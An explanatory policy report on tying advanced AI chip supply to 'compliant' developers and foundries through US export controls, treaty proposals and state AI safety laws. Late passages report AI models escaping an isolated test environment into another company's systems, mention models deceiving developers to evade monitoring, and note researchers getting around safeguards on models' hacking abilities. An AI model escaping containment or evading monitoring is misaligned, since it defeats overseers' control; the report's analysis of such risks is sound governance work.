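# Compliant AI Developers and Compliant Chip Foundries in Export Control

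## How advanced chips reach AI developers, and how export law follows them

Governments use export control law to decide which goods may go abroad, to whom and for what purpose. They could apply it to artificial intelligence by letting foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies have designed, make advanced AI chips only for use by AI developers that meet set conditions. An AI developer here is a company that trains AI models or substantially modifies them. A developer that met the conditions would be a compliant AI developer, and a foundry that limited its advanced production to permitted customers and uses would be a compliant foundry. Existing law has neither category. The closest working models are two US rules. Under the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, foundries vet chip designers. A rule of November 2026 covers data centers and the customers who use them remotely.

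### From designer to developer

A chip designer can stand between a foundry and an AI developer, as Nvidia does with the H100, a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia designs the chip but has no factory, so it orders production from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, which patterns the design onto silicon wafers using a process called 4N. Each chip has 80 billion transistors, according to *H100*, a University of Tübingen guide for users of its computing cluster.

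Next, a packaging company (US rules use the term OSAT, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) takes the dies, the separate pieces of patterned silicon that come off the wafer, mounts them beside stacks of fast memory from another supplier, and tests the finished part. Sometimes the foundry does this work itself. A server maker then builds the chips into machines. Nvidia sells the H100 in its own eight-chip system and also through partner companies, whose servers hold one to eight chips. A data center operator buys the servers and uses them itself or, as a cloud provider, rents them out. The AI developer comes last. Some H100s never reach an AI company. The ones in Tübingen, for example, serve academic researchers, who may well train models on them.

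When a developer rents H100s from a cloud provider, four contracts link it to TSMC. TSMC has a contract with Nvidia, Nvidia with a server maker, the server maker with the cloud provider, and the cloud provider with the developer. A separate packaging company or a distributor adds a fifth. The foundry's customer is usually the chip designer, and even the designer may not know which developer will be using a given chip in two years. A duty about the developer's conduct therefore has to be passed through every one of these contracts, either as a promise that each seller requires from its buyer or as information that each buyer reports back to its seller.

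Some chains are shorter. Google designs its own AI processors, operates the data centers that run them, and trains its own models on them, so a foundry could put its questions about the developer more or less directly to the developer. But Google also rents those processors to other AI companies through its cloud business, and in those cases it is an intermediary between the foundry and the developer.

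The main reason to start at the foundry, despite its distance from the conduct that matters, is that there are so few foundries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing hardware is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, and a small number of companies dominate their design, their fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on. This is a good argument for stopping chips at the foundry but a weaker one for judging developers there, since the concentration is at the top of the supply chain and developers' behavior is at the bottom.

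### Why US law binds a factory in Taiwan

Much of this chain lies outside the United States, but US export law reaches it by regulating the items themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, has jurisdiction over any item "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these items include everything inside the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign-made products that contain enough controlled US content, which for most destinations means more than 25 percent of the product's value.

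A die from a Taiwanese fabrication plant could pass all of those tests and still fall under US law because of the foreign direct product rule. This rule depends on the tools and know-how used to make a product, regardless of its share of American parts. It covers a foreign-made chip if either the chip is the direct product of certain listed technology or software subject to the EAR, or the plant that made it, or any "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of listed US technology or software. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* define a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine of US-derived design is therefore enough to bring a plant's chips under the rule, even if its maker assembled it outside the United States.

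In practice this covers every leading foundry. In the preamble to the foundry due diligence rule, BIS (2025) stated that producing "advanced-node" chips requires US technology, software and tools. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* counts logic chips, which compute rather than store data, as advanced-node if they are made at the 16/14 nanometer manufacturing generation or a more advanced one, or if they use non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea both make chips well beyond that threshold. But the controls reach these foundries only as long as they depend on US technology. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling, in which countries build supply chains that avoid the controls, among the risks of governing AI through hardware.

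The second part of the rule for advanced computing chips concerns their destination, and BIS has widened it. As of late 2024, it covered chips bound for three groups of countries, except allies, and chips bound anywhere for companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing scheme, extended it to chips bound for anywhere in the world. BIS never enforced the scheme and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the worldwide scope survived. This scope is the most useful existing provision for a compliant-foundry rule, because US jurisdiction over an AI chip no longer depends on where the buyer is.

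BIS also offers a model certificate that suppliers can use to warn buyers that an item would be subject to US rules if it went to certain destinations or users. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not treat it as completing a company's checks. It passes information from maker to buyer, while a rule about developers needs information to travel back up the supply chain, which is harder.

### License requirements, and what sets them off

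An item under US jurisdiction needs government approval only if a license requirement applies. US law distinguishes three kinds of transaction that may require a license. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country, even if the item stays where it is. For example, if a data center in Brazil sells its racks to a new operator who leaves them in place, the sale is an in-country transfer.

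The definitions do not cover chips that enter the United States and stay there. Shipping a chip from Taiwan to a data center in Texas is neither an export nor a reexport, and a later change of user in Texas is not an in-country transfer. Many of the largest AI developers are American and do much of their computing in the United States, so a condition on their conduct would probably need some legal basis other than export control.

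When export law covers a movement, the license requirement can depend on the item and its destination, on who will receive the item, or on what the recipient will do with it.

Controls based on the item begin with the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The most powerful AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090.a, and the main test for that entry is total processing performance, or TPP:

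TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working with. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100 "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some calculations involving zeros. The University of Tübingen notes that the figures halve without it, and TPP uses the lower rate, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that by 8 gives the H100 a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 at which ECCN 3A090.a begins. At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same, and a designer cannot get below the threshold by quoting speed at a different precision. The entry also covers chips from 1,600 TPP upward if they pack their computing power densely enough into the silicon. BIS tightened the parameters in October 2023 after learning that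 some chips outside its original limits were nearly as good for training AI models.

TPP measures only the hardware, so it cannot distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. An H100 has the same TPP in a hospital as in a weapons laboratory. Knowing the destination helps only a little. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a license to send these chips to the three country groups, and now also to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to users or uses it has not authorized. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent can receive chips in those five countries without a license if the exporter files reports.

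End-user controls restrict exports based on who receives them. The best known is the Entity List, which names companies that may not receive specified items without a license. It can apply directly to a foundry's deliveries. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese groups that develop advanced computing chips, 13 entities including subsidiaries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries making chips for them need a BIS license before delivery. However, these groups are chip designers and the foundry's own customers, so their names appear on the order.

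Other end-user controls apply to a class of companies rather than to named ones. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even when the chips go to an office somewhere else. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips out of the end-user provisions and into a worldwide, destination-based requirement. When BIS then declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the older restriction had also lapsed, and BIS had to issue guidance confirming that it had not. Headquarters location is about as simple a criterion as a regulator could choose, and conditions on how a developer trains or tests its models would be far harder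 to keep clear through that kind of redrafting.

End-use controls depend on the activity. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, requires a license when a seller knows that chips will go into a data center supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. (The "Super Intelligence (SI)" semiconductors in the text are AI chips. An executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in US rules from late 2026.) This control comes closest to the idea of a compliant AI developer because it depends on which company uses the hardware, rather than which company owns it. However, the test is still mainly where the user is headquartered.

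A compliant-developer rule would be an end-user control with the default reversed. The Entity List and the headquarters test require permission only for the recipients they single out, though other controls may still apply to everyone else. Under the proposed rule, no developer would receive chips until it had shown that it qualified.

BIS can still approve exports that require a license, and the conditions it attaches can serve some of the same purposes. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for certain chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing by a third party in the United States, customer checks and safeguards on remote access. BIS could in principle also attach conditions about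 a developer's practices, without creating a new legal category.

### What a seller has to know

Many end-use and end-user controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user. The legal meaning is broader than the everyday one and includes "reason to know" and, in the definition BIS quotes, "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." An enforcer can infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard of facts or willful avoidance of them. The wording has been in the regulations since 1996, according to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, and US anti-bribery law has used the same standard since 1988 for companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately avoid asking about them.

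A seller therefore cannot avoid liability by ignoring warning signs. But BIS tells exporters in its guidance that if the information they receive contains no "red flags," they may rely on what a customer tells them and have no general duty to verify it. If there is a red flag, the exporter must inquire about the end use, the end user or the final destination. If it cannot resolve the doubt, it should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a license.

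BIS wrote a red flag for foundries that covers chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. An H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would trigger it. The foundry then looks into whether the chip is powerful enough to need a license and where it is going. This inquiry doesn't cover how a developer four contracts away trains its models, and a foundry will rarely come across information about that. Even a direct customer can be hard to assess, as TSMC found in 2024 when a die matching one it had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo turned up inside a Huawei AI processor.

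This makes the ordinary knowledge standard a poor fit for a compliant foundry. The standard penalizes companies that ignore warnings, and a foundry's place in the supply chain keeps it from seeing most of them. The same guidance lets a seller rely on its customer's word unless the regulations expressly require it to check. A rule about compliant developers would therefore have to expressly require checks and list what the foundry must find out and from whom. Otherwise a foundry could legally ask nothing about developers as long as it saw nothing suspicious.

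## Proposals to make chip supply depend on how AI developers behave

Since at least 2023, researchers have been designing rules that use access to chips as leverage over how people build AI, though none of the designs below has become law. They differ on whether the developer, the country it works in, or the chip itself should have to qualify. That choice would determine what a foundry has to find out before starting production.

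### Judging the developer

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most direct version, in which governments would let a company accumulate large numbers of top chips only if it complied with domestic AI regulation. The company would have to notify the government before its largest training runs, explain how it protects its facilities and models, report large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and share safety test results. Regulators might later also require a risk assessment before training and refuse permission if the assessment fell short. The extra scrutiny would begin at training runs of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations used to train a model. A company that refused oversight could not assemble enough chips for a run of that size, but it could continue smaller work.

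This is close to a definition of a compliant AI developer. Belfield expected regulators to concentrate on 5 to 10 of the largest companies. But the scheme does not specify which seller would refuse to supply a company, and if a developer rents its chips, a cloud provider would have to do so.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the seller's role in more detail. It proposes giving governments a "Pause Button" for training runs above a set size. A global council would list the controlled chips and sort buyers into classes that determine who may have chips and how many. National export agencies would then decide whether to license each sale based on the chip, the buyer's class, the intended use and the quantity. Sellers could not ship without a license, and buyers that had used up their quotas could get no more chips. Buyers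 would report how they used their chips, inspectors would visit large buyers, and unauthorized resale or stockpiling would bring penalties.

Before renting out computing power above a threshold, cloud providers would likewise have to verify the customer's identity, collect documents about its project and confirm that it complied with safety regulations.

Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the criteria for classifying developers to the council, and most of the argument would be about those criteria. Their export licenses also have the same gap as current US law. They apply when chips cross the border, so an American developer buying chips already in the United States would not need one. The cloud check would cover some of these developers, but not those that own their hardware.

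### Judging the country

The idea of certifying states instead of companies goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each state's oversight of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also ban exports of specialized chips to uncertified states, and the organization could make both bans a condition of certification.

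Under that last condition, a state that kept trading with an outsider would risk losing its own certificate. Sanctions usually require states to act together, and each state is tempted to let others bear the losses from lost trade. Trager and colleagues point out that under this scheme, states would instead have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement applies a similar idea to chips. It is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept international safeguards. Members would agree not to export large quantities of top AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant. A state that lost access could regain it by complying again.

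Belfield proposes introducing this in stages. The first is a registry of who owns each chip, from fabrication to destruction, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would come next, followed by security features in the chips. In the last stage, members would refuse to supply states outside the system.

Under either plan, a regulator would judge developers, and a foundry or chip seller would mostly need to check a destination against a list. Trager and colleagues would leave the judging to domestic regulators, partly so that states with leading AI companies would not have to reveal industrial secrets to an international body. Belfield's agency would go further and monitor companies and data centers itself, as nuclear inspectors monitor power plants, though Belfield calls this a difference of degree.

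A system that certifies states would also cover developers that buy and use their chips inside the United States, because the country could lose its certificate if it failed to regulate them.

Certifying states is less precise than judging individual developers. A careful developer in an uncertified country would get no chips, and a reckless one in a certified country could keep buying them until its own regulator acted. State certification seems most useful as a backstop. It would discourage countries from becoming what Belfield calls "compute havens", where developers go to escape regulation, but somebody would still have to judge the developers one by one. Belfield's full scheme sets conditions on companies at home and on states abroad.

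*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much stricter treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The coalition's technical body would track every sale of AI chips, with a presumption of approval for sales inside the coalition and a presumption of denial for sales outside it. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips remotely, unless members chose to ban that too.

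Like Belfield's plan, the draft would withhold chips from states outside the system, but it would not let developers earn the right to train frontier models by behaving well. The technical body could only make exceptions for things like medical technology. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the draft's limit. Belfield's extra scrutiny would begin at a hundred times that limit, and developers that passed it could go on building larger models.

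### Conditions on chips and factories

A foundry knows which design it is producing and how many wafers it has made, so some proposals regulate those things directly.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes easing export restrictions for manufacturers that build auditable, tamper-resistant modules into their chips. The modules would record large training runs and report periodically on whether the user was following the rules. A chip that missed a report would lose some of its capability but keep running. Regional authorities, set up under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, would verify the reports and settle disputes, giving importing countries a part in judging compliance.

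Penalties would escalate. A first violation would lead to closer monitoring and an order to fix the problem. If the violation continued, the user's certification would be suspended. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international body, whose member states could respond with export controls. Gomes prefers this to flat bans because developers who are cut off tend to turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and other sources that are harder to monitor.

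In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list measures for chip factories. Inspectors could verify that a plant makes no more than a set number of chips, or that it makes only authorized designs. The paper rates the technological readiness of such inspections "medium", which means that real-world use would take significant effort. It rates verifiably shutting a plant down "high", and verifying that new chips contain the required control mechanisms "low", because those mechanisms do not yet have even working prototypes.

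These ratings are a problem for a selective rule. A foundry could apply a list of authorized designs fairly easily, but the list would not restrict who uses the chips. If the H100 is on the list, careful and reckless developers alike may receive it. The list would begin to affect developers' conduct only if authorized designs had to include modules like the ones Gomes describes, and Barnett and colleagues consider that part the least ready. They also describe a simpler option, a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips, which would not require anyone to judge developers because no developer would receive new chips.

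Al Ramiah and colleagues would limit the quantity of chips produced by requiring chipmakers to hold production licenses, with national quotas coordinated by international agreement. One of their models is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate demand. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota or falsified its figures could lose its license, or its access to essential machines and design software.

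The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to describing a compliant foundry. Monitoring would start at fabrication and follow each AI chip through packaging, sale and installation in a declared facility. Any plant without acceptable tracking would have to stop making AI chips until it had some. The coalition could also cap yearly production so that no member could stockpile chips and then withdraw. The foundry would have to keep its chips within this system, but others would assess the developers.

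### The case for starting at the foundry

The argument from concentration, which Sastry and colleagues made for computing hardware in general, is strongest at this stage of production. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips. Most AI chips use versions of one TSMC manufacturing process, and probably only two or three plants can run it. These plants depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain, where many steps have between one and three manufacturers, with nuclear technology, where each item on the main international control list has between 6 and 59.

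A buyer that TSMC refused would also struggle to find or build a substitute. The existing supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to develop, and Belfield notes that several of its companies remain near-monopolies with high profit margins despite competitors' attempts to break in. However, Scher and colleagues note that China has its own emerging supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

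The side effects of restricting AI chips could be small. Belfield estimates that top AI chips make up under 1 percent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Inspectors could identify them by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, so a rule could exempt phone and car chips.

Finally, the leverage lasts because AI chips go out of date within a few years. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new ones, and governments can withhold the next generation if the developer stops complying.

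This last argument holds for only some developers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a developer cut off today could reach today's frontier two years from now with about a ninth of the computation currently required. Falling behind competitors is a serious penalty for a company that sells AI, but much less of one for someone who wants a particular dangerous capability and doesn't mind getting it late. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on locating existing chips. In their view, the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total becomes.

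### The case against, and the replies

Foundries are also too far from the user to cut off a single developer. If TSMC stopped making an Nvidia chip because one developer had broken the rules, everyone else who had ordered it would lose it too. Only companies further down the supply chain can refuse one developer while serving another.

In practice, most of the proposals give the foundry a more modest role than deciding who deserves chips. Belfield and Al Ramiah and colleagues would have exporters refuse the sale, while the foundry would mainly register the chips it makes. Registration is useful because, if every chip has a recorded identity from the factory onward, investigators who find one in the wrong place can hold its last registered owner responsible.

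Smuggling shows why the record matters. In 2024, Belfield thought diversion was relatively small. Gomes cites a later US Justice Department case against a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would buy roughly 5,000 chips if all of them were H100s. This is small relative to the world market but more than 300 times the cluster size above which their draft would require monitoring. The foundry would not have prevented the smuggling by refusing orders unless it had known where the chips would end up.

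The objection about power is harder to answer. The concentration of chipmaking that makes control at the foundry easy also makes that control easy to abuse, whether to protect favored companies or to punish a rival country. Gomes cites a warning by Vipra that governments could use hardware controls to shut down inconvenient computing, including ordinary commercial work. Refusing to supply new chips is milder than using a remote off-switch, because chips already in use keep running. But it would hurt new companies most, because they have no stock of chips.

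Some evidence suggests that governments would use such power for other purposes. In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Gomes sees the deal, though legally contested, as a sign that governments are willing to use commercial terms as a tool of governance. It also suggests that such terms need not concern safety. The treaty draft could also be misused, because inspectors from both the United States and China must approve every mid-sized training run, so either country could block a developer in Brazil or Germany for any reason.

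Belfield acknowledges that many states would resent a system that allows top chips to some states and not others, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might object. China might see the agreement as one more hostile act. Belfield replies that US controls already divide the world and that the agreement would at least give excluded states a way to gain access. This reply was never very strong for China, because Belfield also expects the certifying agency to consist of US allies, without China. It is even weaker now that BIS considers some chip licenses for China case by case without such an agreement.

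Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their system, but they think the present course is more dangerous because a private company could build superintelligence and leave perhaps 1 to 10 people in control of it. How persuasive this argument is depends on how likely one thinks that outcome is. It also does little to defend the milder proposals, which would let frontier development continue.

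Gomes proposes safeguards that do not depend on that forecast. Several parties would have to approve any enforcement action, independent auditors would have access to tamper-evident records of it, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them. Civil society groups would have seats in the oversight body and the right to challenge its decisions. These safeguards would help, but they all presuppose an international institution. Under current law the United States can unilaterally change the terms on which TSMC supplies its customers, so a compliant-foundry rule built on US export controls would have none of these protections unless Congress or BIS added them.

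An international institution would also need access to chip plants in Taiwan, which would have difficulty joining a treaty alongside China because of its political status. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement similar to the one that covers Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

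## Writing the definition of a compliant AI developer

Most proposals for tying chip supply to developers' behavior leave the criteria to a future council, agency or national regulator. Whoever writes the criteria must decide which developers the rule covers, what counts as a single company, what a developer must do to qualify, who judges compliance, and how a developer can lose and regain its status. Some wording already exists in the safety laws of three US states and the European Union, which define AI developers, and in US export rules, which have tests for ownership and headquarters. Borrowing it causes problems because the safety laws don't deal with chip supply and the export rules have little to do with safety.

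### Which developers the rule covers

The state laws start from training compute. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, including its affiliates', also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use almost the same words.

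About 29,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed would take 100 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold exempts almost everyone. But it is awkward for a rule that sellers must apply before they deliver the chips. A new company that has raised several billion dollars and ordered 30,000 chips is not a frontier developer under these laws until it starts its training run, and by then it has the chips. It does not become a large frontier developer until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

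For chip supply, a better measure is probably how many advanced chips a company owns, rents and has on order. Sellers and cloud providers have records of those chips, but only the developer knows for certain how much computation went into a model. California's legislature seems to have recognized part of this problem. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify this.

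The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and includes other criteria. Gomes explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can rebut this. A model also qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, and the European Commission can designate others using criteria such as the number of parameters or the size of the data set. Capability is closer than compute to what regulators care about, but nobody can measure it before the model exists. A capability test therefore couldn't be applied to a developer's first chip order, though it could be used for later ones.

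Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which reflects the technology of 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The National Law Review notes that this year's amendments to the Act postponed some other duties but kept those for general-purpose models on schedule. The states' threshold is ten times higher, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above it will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, some dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold while more and more ordinary ones exceed it.

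Companies that modify other people's models are the hardest to classify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further for its own purposes) takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it should use a threshold of one third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk.

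The state laws are less clear. They count the original training run together with any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which could mean that a company modifying someone else's model must count the computation used to train it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets New York's law as exempting companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models, but that doesn't settle whether a company that changes the model itself is covered. A chip rule should state whether a developer must count computation that another company used to train the model.

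### Where one company ends

A developer that cannot get chips could ask a sister company to order them, so the definition also needs to specify which affiliated companies it covers. Existing rules determine this by headquarters, control or share of ownership.

The BIS headquarters test for advanced chips also applies to the recipient's ultimate parent, as Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* explains. A subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese if the company at the top of its group is in Shanghai.

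The state laws treat two companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both, even through any number of intermediaries. This test can cover an investor who owns 30 percent of a developer but effectively runs it. However, deciding who controls a company takes judgment and inside information, which a chip seller on another continent may lack.

A share of ownership is easier to calculate. In September 2025 BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, usually called the 50 percent rule. As BIS (2025) summarizes it, the rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any company in which one or more listed companies hold a combined stake of at least half, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a developer and another owned 25 percent, the restrictions would cover the developer even if it were not listed itself. The rule copies one that the US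 Treasury uses for sanctions, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. The Affiliates Rule also added a red flag for sellers who know that a customer has a listed owner but cannot determine the size of the stake, and these sellers need a license.

BIS suspended the 50 percent rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. The rule will then return unless BIS extends the suspension again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the US-China trade truce. If a chip rule defined ownership only by reference to the 50 percent rule, its ownership test would lapse and return with that rule, for reasons unrelated to AI, so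 a drafter would do better to write the test out in full.

A percentage test is also easy to design around. A 49 percent stake passes, whatever voting rights come with it. Adding a control test would close that gap, provided the regulator has the information. New York's law is one source, because it requires large, privately held developers to list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of them or did in the previous five years. Several listed companies with 4 percent each would still not appear, and a publicly traded developer has to name only owners of 50 percent or more.

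### What a developer is and what it does

Status tests cover where a company is headquartered, who owns it and whether it is on a denied list, while conduct tests cover what it does, such as how it guards its models or checks its customers.

An exporter in Taipei can often check a customer's status from corporate records and government lists, and that status seldom changes from month to month. The exporter can't see how well a laboratory in San Francisco protects its model weights, a trained model's numerical parameters. A laboratory that passes an inspection in January may copy its weights to an insecure server in March. But status tests give developers no reason to behave better and, like the certification of countries, can pass a careless developer and fail a careful one.

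The obvious compromise is for someone close to the developer to examine its conduct and publish whether it complies. A seller then only needs to check a list, much as foundries can under the US system of approved chip designers. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would have had the state publish the names of large developers that had filed their disclosure statements, and sellers anywhere could have looked them up. That list would have shown only that a company had filed its statement, so a list for chip sellers would have to certify more.

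The state laws suggest some of what it could certify. All three require large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, secure unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. Beyond that, they differ:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
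| Disclosure statement needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

These duties are mostly about documents. A developer has to describe how it secures its weights, but the laws do not set a minimum level of security. A developer with weak security could comply by describing it accurately and following that description.

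The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Unauthorized access to model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a frontier model, the developer might not have to report it. That would be a very serious failure for export control, because the thief would get the product of tens of thousands of chips without buying them.

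Failures during testing can also fall outside the definition. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that a substantial share of near-term risk comes from how developers deploy and contain their models, and that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release. They point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Under the state laws, a developer would probably have to report such a break-in only if it caused death, injury or enormous damage, or if the models had deceived their developer to get around its monitoring. A chip rule could require developers to report stolen weights and failed containment regardless of the damage.

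The definition should also limit who a developer's customers can be. A developer can sell access to its models to people who could never have bought the chips, and denying them chips achieves less if the developer doesn't check its customers. But these checks take time to build, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026.

### Who decides

Self-certification is the cheapest option. New York uses it for its disclosure statement, in which the developer reports its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state can penalize false information. The law also lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation of its main duties, such as following the published framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the year's revenue. If access to chips were at stake, both the penalty for being caught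 in a false statement and the benefit of making one would be much larger.

Illinois will rely on auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this as the feature that sets Illinois apart from the other two states. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

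This is a fairly strong model, with two weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it writes the framework that the auditor checks it against, so an auditor could find full compliance with a bad framework. If access to chips depended on the audit, the government would have to set minimum standards for the framework.

Governments can also decide directly, as the US government did with Anthropic, without any published standard for frontier models. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a license to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the decision to reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.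 Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from domestic ones that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Two weeks later, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" have Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) explains that an annex to the letter named the partners. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models.

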